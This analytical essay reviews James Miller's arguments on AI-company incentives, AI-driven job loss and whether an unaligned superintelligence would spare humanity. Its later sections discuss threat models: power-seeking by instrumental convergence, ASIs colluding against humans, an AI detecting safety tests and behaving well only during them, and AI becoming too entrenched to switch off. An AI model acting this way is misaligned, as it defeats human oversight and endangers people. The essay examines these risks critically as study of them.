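The two bonds in Miller's old Overcoming Bias comment, each with a 1% chance of paying $1,000, show how far prices can differ from probabilities. Suppose, ignoring interest, that a dollar is worth twice as much to people in a bad economy. If the bond that pays in tolerable times sells for $10, the one that pays in bad times sells for $20, and anyone who read the prices as probabilities would think the bad economy twice as likely. A third bond might also have a 1% chance of paying $1,000, but pay only if AI has made everyone ten times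 richer. If *k* is 1, that bond would sell for about $1, and its chance of paying would appear to be only 0.1%.

Share prices can leave out some outcomes entirely. Miller explained how in *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*, a July 2013 MIRI interview by Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute. He argued that if a huge asteroid might hit the earth, you should be willing to bet everything you own that it will miss, because if it hits, nobody will be left to collect.

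Miller's 2012 book chapter *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business* considers a company trying to build AGI. The company may fail, make its investors rich, or set off an intelligence explosion that makes money worthless by ending either scarcity or humanity. Suppose the chances are 10% for failure, 10% for riches and 80% for making money worthless. In the outcomes where money still has value, the company succeeds half the time. If success means $100 a share and failure means nothing, its shares should sell for about $50, the same as those of an ordinary company with even odds. If the 80% were ordinary failure instead, they would sell for about $10.

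In the interview, Miller imagines an entrepreneur who can't raise money because the chance of riches is too low. The entrepreneur switches to an "evil" research plan that has the same chance of riches but destroys humanity if it fails. The company can now truthfully tell investors that no other share is likely to do better. Muehlhauser objected that investors could refuse to fund it. Miller answered with the story of Mithril and the Balrog, which he turned into a fable four years later, and said that one investor's money barely changes the risk. That is true of someone with $1,000 to invest, but not of a fund big enough to decide whether the company survives.

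The asteroid gives people a reason to spend money today rather than invest it, but no reason to prefer one share over another, because it would ruin both. If there is an 80% chance that money will be irrelevant next year, a bond that promises $100 then is worth only about $20 now, which implies an interest rate of 400%. So interest rates could reveal the danger even if Miller is right that share prices would not, provided people act on what they believe.

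In Miller's chapter, a single public company develops the whole system in one go and succeeds so fast that nobody else can react. Hanson thought this setup "quite extreme, and quite unlikely". He expected an industry in which each company competes with several others to make a small part of the product, and each innovation adds only a little. Miller conceded that his analysis is worthless to anyone who sees almost no chance of an intelligence explosion, and that the history of technology supports Hanson's view. But he saw a significant chance of an explosion, because an AI that could rewrite and test its own code might go from human level to something far smarter within days. Today, several AI companies compete closely, as Hanson expected, but each builds a complete model, as in Miller's chapter, rather than a small part of one.

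The most popular LessWrong reply to the three economists questioned whether the people setting prices had thought about AI. Share prices predict company profits because traders study companies for a living. The commenter doubted that anyone at a trading firm was studying how AI timelines would affect interest rates, and concluded that those rates could not reflect information traders had not considered. Mowshowitz mostly agreed. He pointed out that people who trade on their views about AI control almost none of the money in the interest rate market, and that share prices did not peak until 20 February 2020, when the coronavirus was already spreading.

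Another commenter answered that this rejects the efficient market hypothesis, while the economists' argument was for people who accept it. Traders were also thinking hard about AI, for instance about how ChatGPT would affect internet search, but someone can study its effect on Google's profits without asking whether it affects the price of a thirty-year bond. One reader tried for nearly two months to bet on higher rates through futures contracts for December 2032, offering better and better terms, and found almost nobody to trade with. This is slight evidence that investors had not considered AI's effect on long-term rates.

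Mowshowitz also thought the bet against low interest rates was a poor one. He estimated that it would return about 10% even under favourable assumptions, and thought anyone who expected AI would do better to buy shares in companies that stood to gain from it. A mispricing can last if traders would earn little by correcting it. He had locked in a 30-year mortgage at 2.5% in 2021 and said he had made more from that than from all his other income since, but AI was only a minor reason he took it out. Someone who bet against low rates because of AI could have made money even if they were wrong about AI.

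### Jobs that employers don't fill

Employers have to consider AI when they decide whom to hire and train. In a LessWrong comment, Miller suggested that businesses might look ahead and stop hiring for new jobs, because training takes a while and firing people is expensive. His 2026 essay "Past Automation Replaced Jobs. AI Will Replace Workers." makes this point part of a larger argument.

The essay begins with the textbook answer to the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. Machines made cloth cheaper, people spent the savings on other things, and displaced workers moved into new jobs. Miller thinks workers could find those jobs because each machine did one kind of task and people could still do many others. AI is learning to do the mental work that displaced workers would now move into. It also makes software cheap to write, so firms can automate small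 office tasks that were never worth a programmer's time, and he expects robots to follow. He compares workers to horses, which engines replaced even though breeders kept improving them.

Economists often reply with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Miller imagines robots in Antarctica that make a doughnut in a second and a "gravity controller" in a minute. Humans need a minute to make a doughnut and can't make the controller. If humans trade 100 doughnuts for one controller, the robots spend 60 seconds making it instead of 100 seconds making doughnuts, and humans get a device they couldn't make themselves.

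Miller objects that humans need a kitchen to make doughnuts. Suppose a human makes $6 worth in an hour and a robot makes $360 worth. If kitchens are scarce, firms with robots will bid the rent above $6 an hour, and humans who rent one will lose money even if they work for nothing. Trade can continue, but the gains go to kitchen owners.

Fortune (2026) quoted the economist Alex Imas making the point that if nobody works, nobody will buy anything. Miller answers that the owners of machines would have more to spend, and that governments could buy things themselves and pay benefits to everyone else. This would keep demand up, but Miller acknowledges that it would leave most people dependent on whoever controls the machines.

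Other economists criticise the comparison with horses, though not in reply to Miller. Albrecht's *You are not a horse* (2026) disputes the popular argument that AI will do to workers what tractors did to horses. The think tank ICLE points out that the conclusion would follow if AI were a perfect substitute for human labour, since any cost advantage would push firms towards using only AI. The conclusion depends almost entirely on that assumption, which hides large differences between tasks, industries and workers. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* likewise suggests that AI will take over many tasks within jobs, but perhaps not the jobs themselves. Miller argues for the assumption by going through office work, exceptions, creative work and physical work in turn, so the dispute is mostly about how capable and how cheap AI will become. He accepts that some people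 will pay extra for a human, but expects them to be as rare as people who prefer a rickshaw to a car. Chess is a counterexample, because programs have beaten the best players for decades and those players still earn a living.

Miller's claim about hiring holds even if AI is far from a perfect substitute for human workers. Training a graduate, like building the factory, is an upfront investment that takes years to recoup. Suppose training costs a firm $50,000 in the first year, the graduate then brings in $20,000 a year more than their pay, and letting them go costs $10,000. If the job lasts ten years, the firm gains at least $120,000. If AI takes over the job after three years, the firm loses $20,000, so it shouldn't hire the graduate even though no AI can do the work today. In the essay, Miller expects the first sign of trouble to be fewer internships and junior openings, well before mass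 unemployment.

Jacobin's *The Bosses’ Oldest Dream* (2026) cites Stanford economists' analysis of payroll data, which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the fields most exposed to AI fell 16% in just over a year. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, thinks that about ten people with AI could now do most of what 35 did when he ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers. He sees difficult problems in "certain pockets of the labor market" and worries about the people who learn by doing such work. Smith (2026), in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*, argues instead that human labour is still thriving and that people in technology believe in displacement mostly on faith. Smith and the Stanford economists could both be right, since young workers in a few fields are a small part of the workforce.

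Miller's essay calls a healthy job market weak evidence that workers are safe, because firms may not yet have learned how to reorganize around AI. That may be true, but then strong employment figures can hardly count against his view. The comment about hiring is easier to test. If AI is already doing the junior work, openings should fall most where firms use it most. If firms are instead acting on a forecast, openings should fall most in jobs that take long to train for and are costly to cut, even at firms that barely use AI. The 16% figure doesn't show which is happening. Rogers (2026), in *Here's why I'm still not panicking about AI, 88,000 layoffs later*, blames the jobs slump on hype about AI rather than on AI itself. Rogers means this as reassurance, but employers who hold back because of hype are doing what Miller described, and graduates miss out on those jobs even if the forecast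 is wrong.

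## Whether an unaligned superintelligence would spare humanity, and how to act on the odds

If nobody stops the race to build ASI and nobody learns to align it, human survival depends on what the ASI does with people. Miller's fullest discussion of this is *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* (2023), an essay he entered in an Open Philanthropy contest for arguments that might change the foundation's views on AI. He put humanity's chance of survival at 10 to 40%. He thought the best hope was that even an unaligned ASI might see some practical benefit in keeping humans and leaving them a small part of the universe's resources.

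### What the 10 to 40% rests on

Miller splits the problem of whether an unaligned superintelligence would spare humanity into smaller questions and names the main disagreement on each, but he doesn't calculate the odds. The first question is whether intelligence brings kindness. According to the "orthogonality thesis" it doesn't, because a mind of any intelligence can have any goal, even making as many paperclips as possible. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson prefers to ask what values an AI would pick up from training on human writing. Miller suggests testing this by asking whether an AI trained on the internet, where people love cats, would kill countless cats for a tiny gain in its own goal.

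Miller isn't sure that a more human AI would be safer, because it might also be more inclined to cruelty. He compares a random superintelligence, with a 99% chance of wiping out humanity and a 1% chance of helping it prosper, to one trained on human data, with a 90% chance of supporting survival, a 9% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of making people suffer, and says he is uncertain which is better. If extinction counts as 0 and a good future as 1, the random one is better only if the suffering is more than 89 times as bad as the good future is good, which is a strong claim, though someone could believe it.

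The usual argument that an ASI would seek power, called "instrumental convergence", is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no off switch. In Miller's example, an ASI told to keep a cup on a table for a week rearranges the solar system to make failure a little less likely. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Miller on Twitter that few of the smartest scientists want to lead, and that AI assistants won't want to take over unless someone builds that drive into them. But scientists who don't want to lead still compete for grants and laboratory space, and the argument depends only on that kind of ambition.

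Miller also doubts that people could tell a trustworthy ASI from a dangerous one. King Lear divided his kingdom between the two daughters who flattered him and banished the honest one, who admitted that she would also love her husband. Similarly, people might choose an AI that cares only about paperclips and lies about it over one that admits to caring about paperclips as well as people.

Miller's pessimistic guess is a 10% chance that aliens are nearby, a 50% chance that they would stop an ASI from exterminating humanity, and a 50% chance that they would do so without killing everyone themselves. Multiplying these gives a 2.5% chance of rescue, a quarter of his lowest survival estimate. His evidence is the US Navy's UFO sightings and the absence of giant structures around other stars, which he takes as a sign that the aliens like the universe as it is. But we would also expect to see no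 such structures if there were no aliens nearby.

### Whether ASIs would respect human property

Miller's main argument that an unaligned superintelligence might spare humanity relies on markets. Several ASIs would need to trade with one another, and prices would help them plan just as they help people. If one of them took everything humans own, the others would learn that the strong are allowed to rob the weak. Any of them might later become weak, so they might all prefer to leave human property alone.

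An unaligned superintelligence would give up little by sparing humanity, since the Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the sun's light. A superintelligence that owned all the rest would be worse off taking Earth's share if the theft raised its own risk of being robbed of the rest by more than one in two billion.

Miller borrows Hanson's comparison to rich pensioners, whom people don't murder for their money. But almost everyone expects to grow old, while no ASI expects to become human. ASIs could safely agree to respect only one another's property. Miller accepts that they might run markets without people, or that one ASI might eliminate its rivals.

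As in his shortform thread, Miller worries that ASIs able to read one another's code could ally against humans. If people can't build ASIs that people can read, he suggests, they might need to build ones that even ASIs can't read. A commenter replied that anyone unable to build the first kind would also be unable to build the second, and Miller said this might be right.

### A letter to the machine

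Two months before the contest essay, Miller had put the case to the ASI itself. Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2023), in *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, addressed a "Dear Computer Superintelligence" that neither loves nor hates people but could use their atoms. Nearly all of their reasons appeal to the ASI's own interest, and each needs something to be true:

| Reason to spare humanity | What has to be true |
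|---|---|
| Humans may turn out to be useful | The ASI can't yet tell, and keeping them costs less than recreating them |
| Other AIs will trust you more | They exist, and see the killing of humans as a threat to themselves |
| Your chance to kill us may be a trap | Somebody hid a safeguard that an ASI can't find |
| You may be in a simulation | Whoever runs it rewards AIs that spare humans |
| Aliens, a hidden aligned AI or humans in parallel worlds may respond | They exist, can find out, and want humans alive |
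| AIs you create may follow your example | They will treat their maker as you treated yours |
| You may have misunderstood your own goals | Better understanding would favour humans |
| There may be a universal morality | It protects humans, and the ASI would obey it |
| You could set your score to infinity and stop | The ASI wants the score and doesn't need people's atoms to protect it |
| We can bargain, for instance by producing data | Humans can supply something the ASI can't get more cheaply |

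One reader, replying as an AI that only wants to make squiggles, said it would keep humans while it was unsure whether they were useful, but would soon work out the best strategy, so its uncertainty wouldn't protect them for long. The letter partly anticipates this objection, noting that an ASI planning to turn planets into computers must expect to learn much more. A similar letter, *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don’t Turn Off the Simulation*, adds that humans might notice the AI's blind spots. On either argument, people would be safe only until the AI stopped learning or found a better way to check itself.

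The possibility of traps, simulations or aliens gives the ASI a reason to spare humanity even if each is very unlikely. If sparing the Earth means giving up one part in two billion of what the ASI could have, a one-in-a-million chance that somebody will punish it for killing humans seems more than enough reason to spare them. Miller and his co-authors try to raise that chance by promising to be kind to any simulated ASI that respects humanity, if they ever have power over one.

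But equally unlikely scenarios would give the ASI a reason to kill humans. A simulator might be looking for ruthless AIs, and aliens might prefer a galaxy without humans. The ASI should compare the chance that it would be punished for killing humans with the chance that it would be punished for sparing them, and nobody knows which is larger. One commenter made this general point and added that telling an AI it may be in a simulation could make it more deceptive. It might behave well only until it was convinced that nobody was testing it.

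If humans are free to build a rival ASI, sparing them means accepting that risk as well as giving up some sunlight. An AI could avoid the risk by keeping a small captive population, which would still satisfy most of the reasons in the table. Another commenter worried about this possibility, that the letter might replace a risk of extinction with a risk of lives not worth living. The letter asks for conditions no worse than today's, but it gives the ASI little reason to provide them.

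Its last argument is that keeping humans alive would take few resources. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of MIRI expects a truly indifferent AI to destroy all sentient life from Earth anyway, because even a small use of resources is a reason to kill if the AI gets nothing in return. The argument is much stronger for an AI that cares about people even slightly, since that would be enough to justify using the few resources needed.

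### Whether the letter could change anything

The most common complaint was that a superintelligence would already know every argument in the letter. The letter draws heavily on an earlier one, *Message to Any Future AI*, by Alexey Turchin, a writer on existential risk. Turchin's answer to the complaint was that he was writing to a young AI, already smarter than people but still improving itself and not yet all-powerful. A critic replied that such an AI would see that the writer wanted to persuade it whether or not the arguments were true.

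The letter might also influence future AIs by becoming part of their training data. Its authors invited readers to spread copies for this reason, and one sceptical commenter thought this was the only way it could help. Experiments now show that writing about AI in training data can affect how models behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on different amounts of such writing. Adding many synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs cut the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about misbehaving AIs raised it. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

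This supports the idea of influencing an AI through what it reads, but not necessarily through this letter. The helpful documents were numerous and described AIs behaving well. Miller's letter is a single document, and it describes its reader as an AI that probably wants something like paperclips and may be about to kill everyone. If models learn more from how a text describes AIs than from its arguments, copies of the letter could do harm.

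The replies will also reach future models. Another LessWrong member posted a counter-letter, also called *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, with reasons *not* to preserve humanity, though the member admitted that some of the original reasons were valid. Chakrabarti's *Epistle to the Successor* (2025) rewrote the original to be less centred on humans and to include the ecosystem they depend on.

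### Conquerors and the conquered

"Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors" (January 2024) compares Miller's hope that several ASIs would be safer than one with the rivalry among the Spaniards who invaded Mexico. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez with a larger force to arrest Hernán Cortés. Cortés attacked Narváez's camp at night, captured him and recruited most of his men. The Aztecs then faced more Spaniards, and historians usually trace the smallpox epidemic that followed to Narváez's fleet.

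The Tlaxcalans, who were enemies of the Aztecs, did better. Cortés needed their soldiers, and under Spanish rule they kept their own local government and some privileges for generations, though disease still killed most of them. Their case supports Miller's view that being useful to a stronger party can help, at least while that party has enemies. Humans who run power stations and chip factories might have similar bargaining power with competing AIs until robots can do that work.

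The partition of Africa is a worse precedent for his hope. European states negotiated borders and respected one another's claims, as Miller's ASIs would, but they largely ignored the property and institutions of the Africans who lived there. Miller himself used the example in a later essay, *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026), to show how stronger powers treat a weaker society as raw material.

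That essay collects historical cases that illustrate thirteen risks from ASI. Three are about power, with a stronger party taking over, systems with very different goals all seeking control, or hired protectors turning on their employers. Seven are about systems that game their targets, act too fast for people to intervene, manipulate human minds, cause mass suffering, learn to deceive their inspectors, become too important to switch off, or drift from their original purpose. The other three are competitive races, externalities, and leaders who knowingly gamble on disaster.

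The Janissaries are Miller's best example on hired protectors, because the Ottoman sultans tried so hard to make them loyal. Officials took boys from Christian families in the Balkans, converted them to Islam and raised them in barracks as the sultan's slaves, without family or land that might divide their loyalty. This worked for generations, but the corps eventually grew rich, formed ties in Istanbul and began to act in its own interest. It killed Sultan Osman II and blocked military reform under Selim III. Isolating the soldiers had made them loyal to the corps. An AI trained to have no outside interests might also develop interests of its own.

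But the sultans won in the end. Mahmud II used loyal troops to destroy the Janissaries in 1826, and his dynasty lasted almost another century.

Miller uses Volkswagen as an example of deception. Its engineers wrote software that detected official emissions tests and made the engine run cleanly only during them. An AI that recognizes safety tests could do the same. Researchers in West Virginia found the excess emissions by measuring them on the road. This suggests testing AI systems in conditions they can't tell from ordinary use, though that is harder if a system is looking for signs of a test.

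The most important criticism of the essay was that it leaves out successful defences. A reader pointed out that most governments are not run by their guards and that life flourishes despite cancer and parasites. To show that ASI is dangerous, Miller would have to explain why similar defences wouldn't work against it. Miller agreed that including successful defences would have made the essay stronger. A list of forty failures looks the same whether they came from fifty attempts, an 80% failure rate, or from 4,000, a 1% rate. The essay therefore answers people who say that nothing like these risks has ever happened, but it gives little evidence of how likely the risks are.

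As one precedent, Miller wrote that Soviet factories with targets set in tons made a few huge, useless nails, but the story is fictional. Readers traced it to a 1954 cartoon in the satirical magazine *Krokodil*. One of them offered a real case, the "Ryazan miracle". In 1959 the head of the Communist Party in the Ryazan region promised to triple meat deliveries in a year. The region met the target by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock, and production then collapsed. The Ryazan case supports Miller's point just as well, but the mistake shows how easily someone collecting precedents can include a story because it fits the argument.

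Matthew Barnett argues more broadly in *Against Most AI Risk Analogies* that people mistake analogies for arguments, so a vivid comparison gives the impression of a credible model of AI where there isn't one. *Analysis of Key AI Analogies* is more favourable to analogies but warns against relying on a single one. Miller avoids that problem by using dozens, but he chose nearly all of them because they ended badly.

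### Betting on your own survival

In *Quantum Immortality* (2024), Miller and Turchin asked whether people who accept odds like Miller's should act differently because of quantum immortality, an idea based on the "many-worlds" view of quantum mechanics. On that view, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Believers in quantum immortality add that you will only ever experience branches in which you survive, so you should expect to survive.

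In Miller's thought experiment, you guess the tenth digit of π, which you don't know, and go to sleep. Someone then flips seven quantum coins and kills you unless your guess was right or all seven coins land heads. Suppose 1,280 people try this, each with a different unknown digit. About 128 guess correctly and live. Of the 1,152 who guess wrong, one in 128 gets seven heads, so nine more live. Of the 137 survivors, 93% guessed correctly.

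You can't learn the digits of π by believing in quantum immortality, so it would be absurd to go to sleep 93% confident in your guess, even though being certain to survive seems to imply that you should. Miller points out that the digit is the same in every branch, while the coin results vary. You should therefore expect a 90% chance that your guess is wrong and the coins save you.

He then replaces the digit with a 10% chance that people who fear AI are wrong, and the coins with a one in 128 chance that humanity gets extremely lucky. If humanity survives, the first way of reasoning gives a 93% chance that AI was never that dangerous, and the second gives only a 10% chance. The difference matters to investors, because Miller expects AI companies to become far more valuable if the fears are justified and humanity is merely lucky. It also matters to people who care about their reputation, since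 survivors of an obvious lucky escape would think the worriers had been wise.

The simplest reply is to deny that survival is certain. Of the 1,280 people, 1,143 die, and having no experience afterwards doesn't make those deaths less likely. The chance that a guess is right is 10% before the experiment and 93% for someone who wakes up, and the two figures are consistent. As with the asteroid bet, money matters only if somebody survives to spend it, so the investor can use the 93% without assuming quantum immortality.

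Quantum immortality would also make terrible decisions look good. A believer should repeatedly accept a dollar to flip a quantum coin that kills them painlessly on tails. After twenty flips, they would be alive in about one branch in a million and their family would be grieving in the rest. Turchin and Miller (2025) concluded in a journal version that combining quantum immortality with a high estimate of AI doom requires going beyond simple Bayesian reasoning, but it is easier to drop quantum immortality.

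The original essay gives more weight to the idea that future survival might leave traces in the present. It suggests that people may be living in a world where war over Taiwan looks likely because such a war would cut off the supply of AI chips and delay disaster. But people in the doomed branches are also alive today and see the same tensions, so until the disaster happens, no one can tell from being alive which kind of branch they are in.

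### Warning Andromeda

Miller has also argued for using radio to warn other civilisations about an ASI from Earth. In *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* he describes the worst case as a universe full of happy life in which humans are the most advanced species and their ASI destroys trillions of inhabited worlds. A warning could help because radio travels at the speed of light and spaceships are slower. If the ships travel at a fraction *v* of light speed, then

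warning time in years = distance in light years × (1 ÷ *v* − 1).

The Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light years away. If the signal and the ships leave at the same time:

| Speed of the ships | Warning time at Andromeda |
|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 2.5 million years |
| 90% | 280,000 years |
| 99% | 25,000 years |
| 99.99% | 250 years |

If the superintelligence spread at 90% of light speed, a civilisation in Andromeda would have about as long to prepare as *Homo sapiens* has existed, while one 100 light years away would have 11 years. More distant listeners would have more time but receive a fainter signal. The signal would be about six million times weaker at Andromeda than at 1,000 light years.

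The case for sending the warning is that even a tiny chance of saving a whole civilisation justifies the cost. Suppose the project costs $1 billion, and there is a 10% chance that an ASI escapes from Earth and heads for Andromeda, a one in 1,000 chance that somebody there hears and understands the message, and a one in 100 chance that the warning makes the difference between survival and extinction. The chance of success is then one in a million. If success would save ten billion beings, that is 10,000 expected lives at $100,000 each, twenty times the cost of saving a life through the charity in the earlier example about the dwarf's job. If it would save a trillion, the cost falls to $1,000 each, a fifth of the charity's. Whether the warning is worth sending therefore depends almost entirely on numbers that nobody knows.

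A tiny chance of harm counts too. The message might teach its listeners to build what it warns about, or reach someone hostile closer to Earth. The $1 billion could also go towards preventing the disaster. If that cut the risk of extinction by one chance in 10,000, it would save 800,000 expected lives on Earth and protect the aliens as well. So the size of the stakes alone doesn't justify the warning. Sending it would have to do more good than spending the money on prevention, which is more plausible if further spending on prevention would achieve little or an existing transmitter could send the message cheaply.

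Sending a warning to aliens might also help humans. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* suggests that aliens could learn from Earth's radio signals whether an ASI had killed its makers, and might refuse to trust one that had. A deliberate message would make them more likely to find out. An ASI that expected to meet aliens would then have a slightly better reason to keep humans alive.

### Deciding in advance

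In the contest essay Miller also worries that people will become so dependent on AI that they refuse to disconnect it even after learning that it may kill them. A possible remedy is an agreement like the "werewolf contracts" he defended on Overcoming Bias. People who can still do without AI could agree when to switch it off and appoint a guardian to enforce the agreement later.

A case in *Precedents for the Unprecedented* shows how this might fail. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and used it in November 2023. More than 90% of the staff threatened to resign, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left. Whether or not the board was right, its authority had little effect once so many people depended on the person it was supposed to oversee. A guardian with the legal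 right to switch off an ASI would face the same problem unless people could manage without the ASI long enough for the guardian to act.
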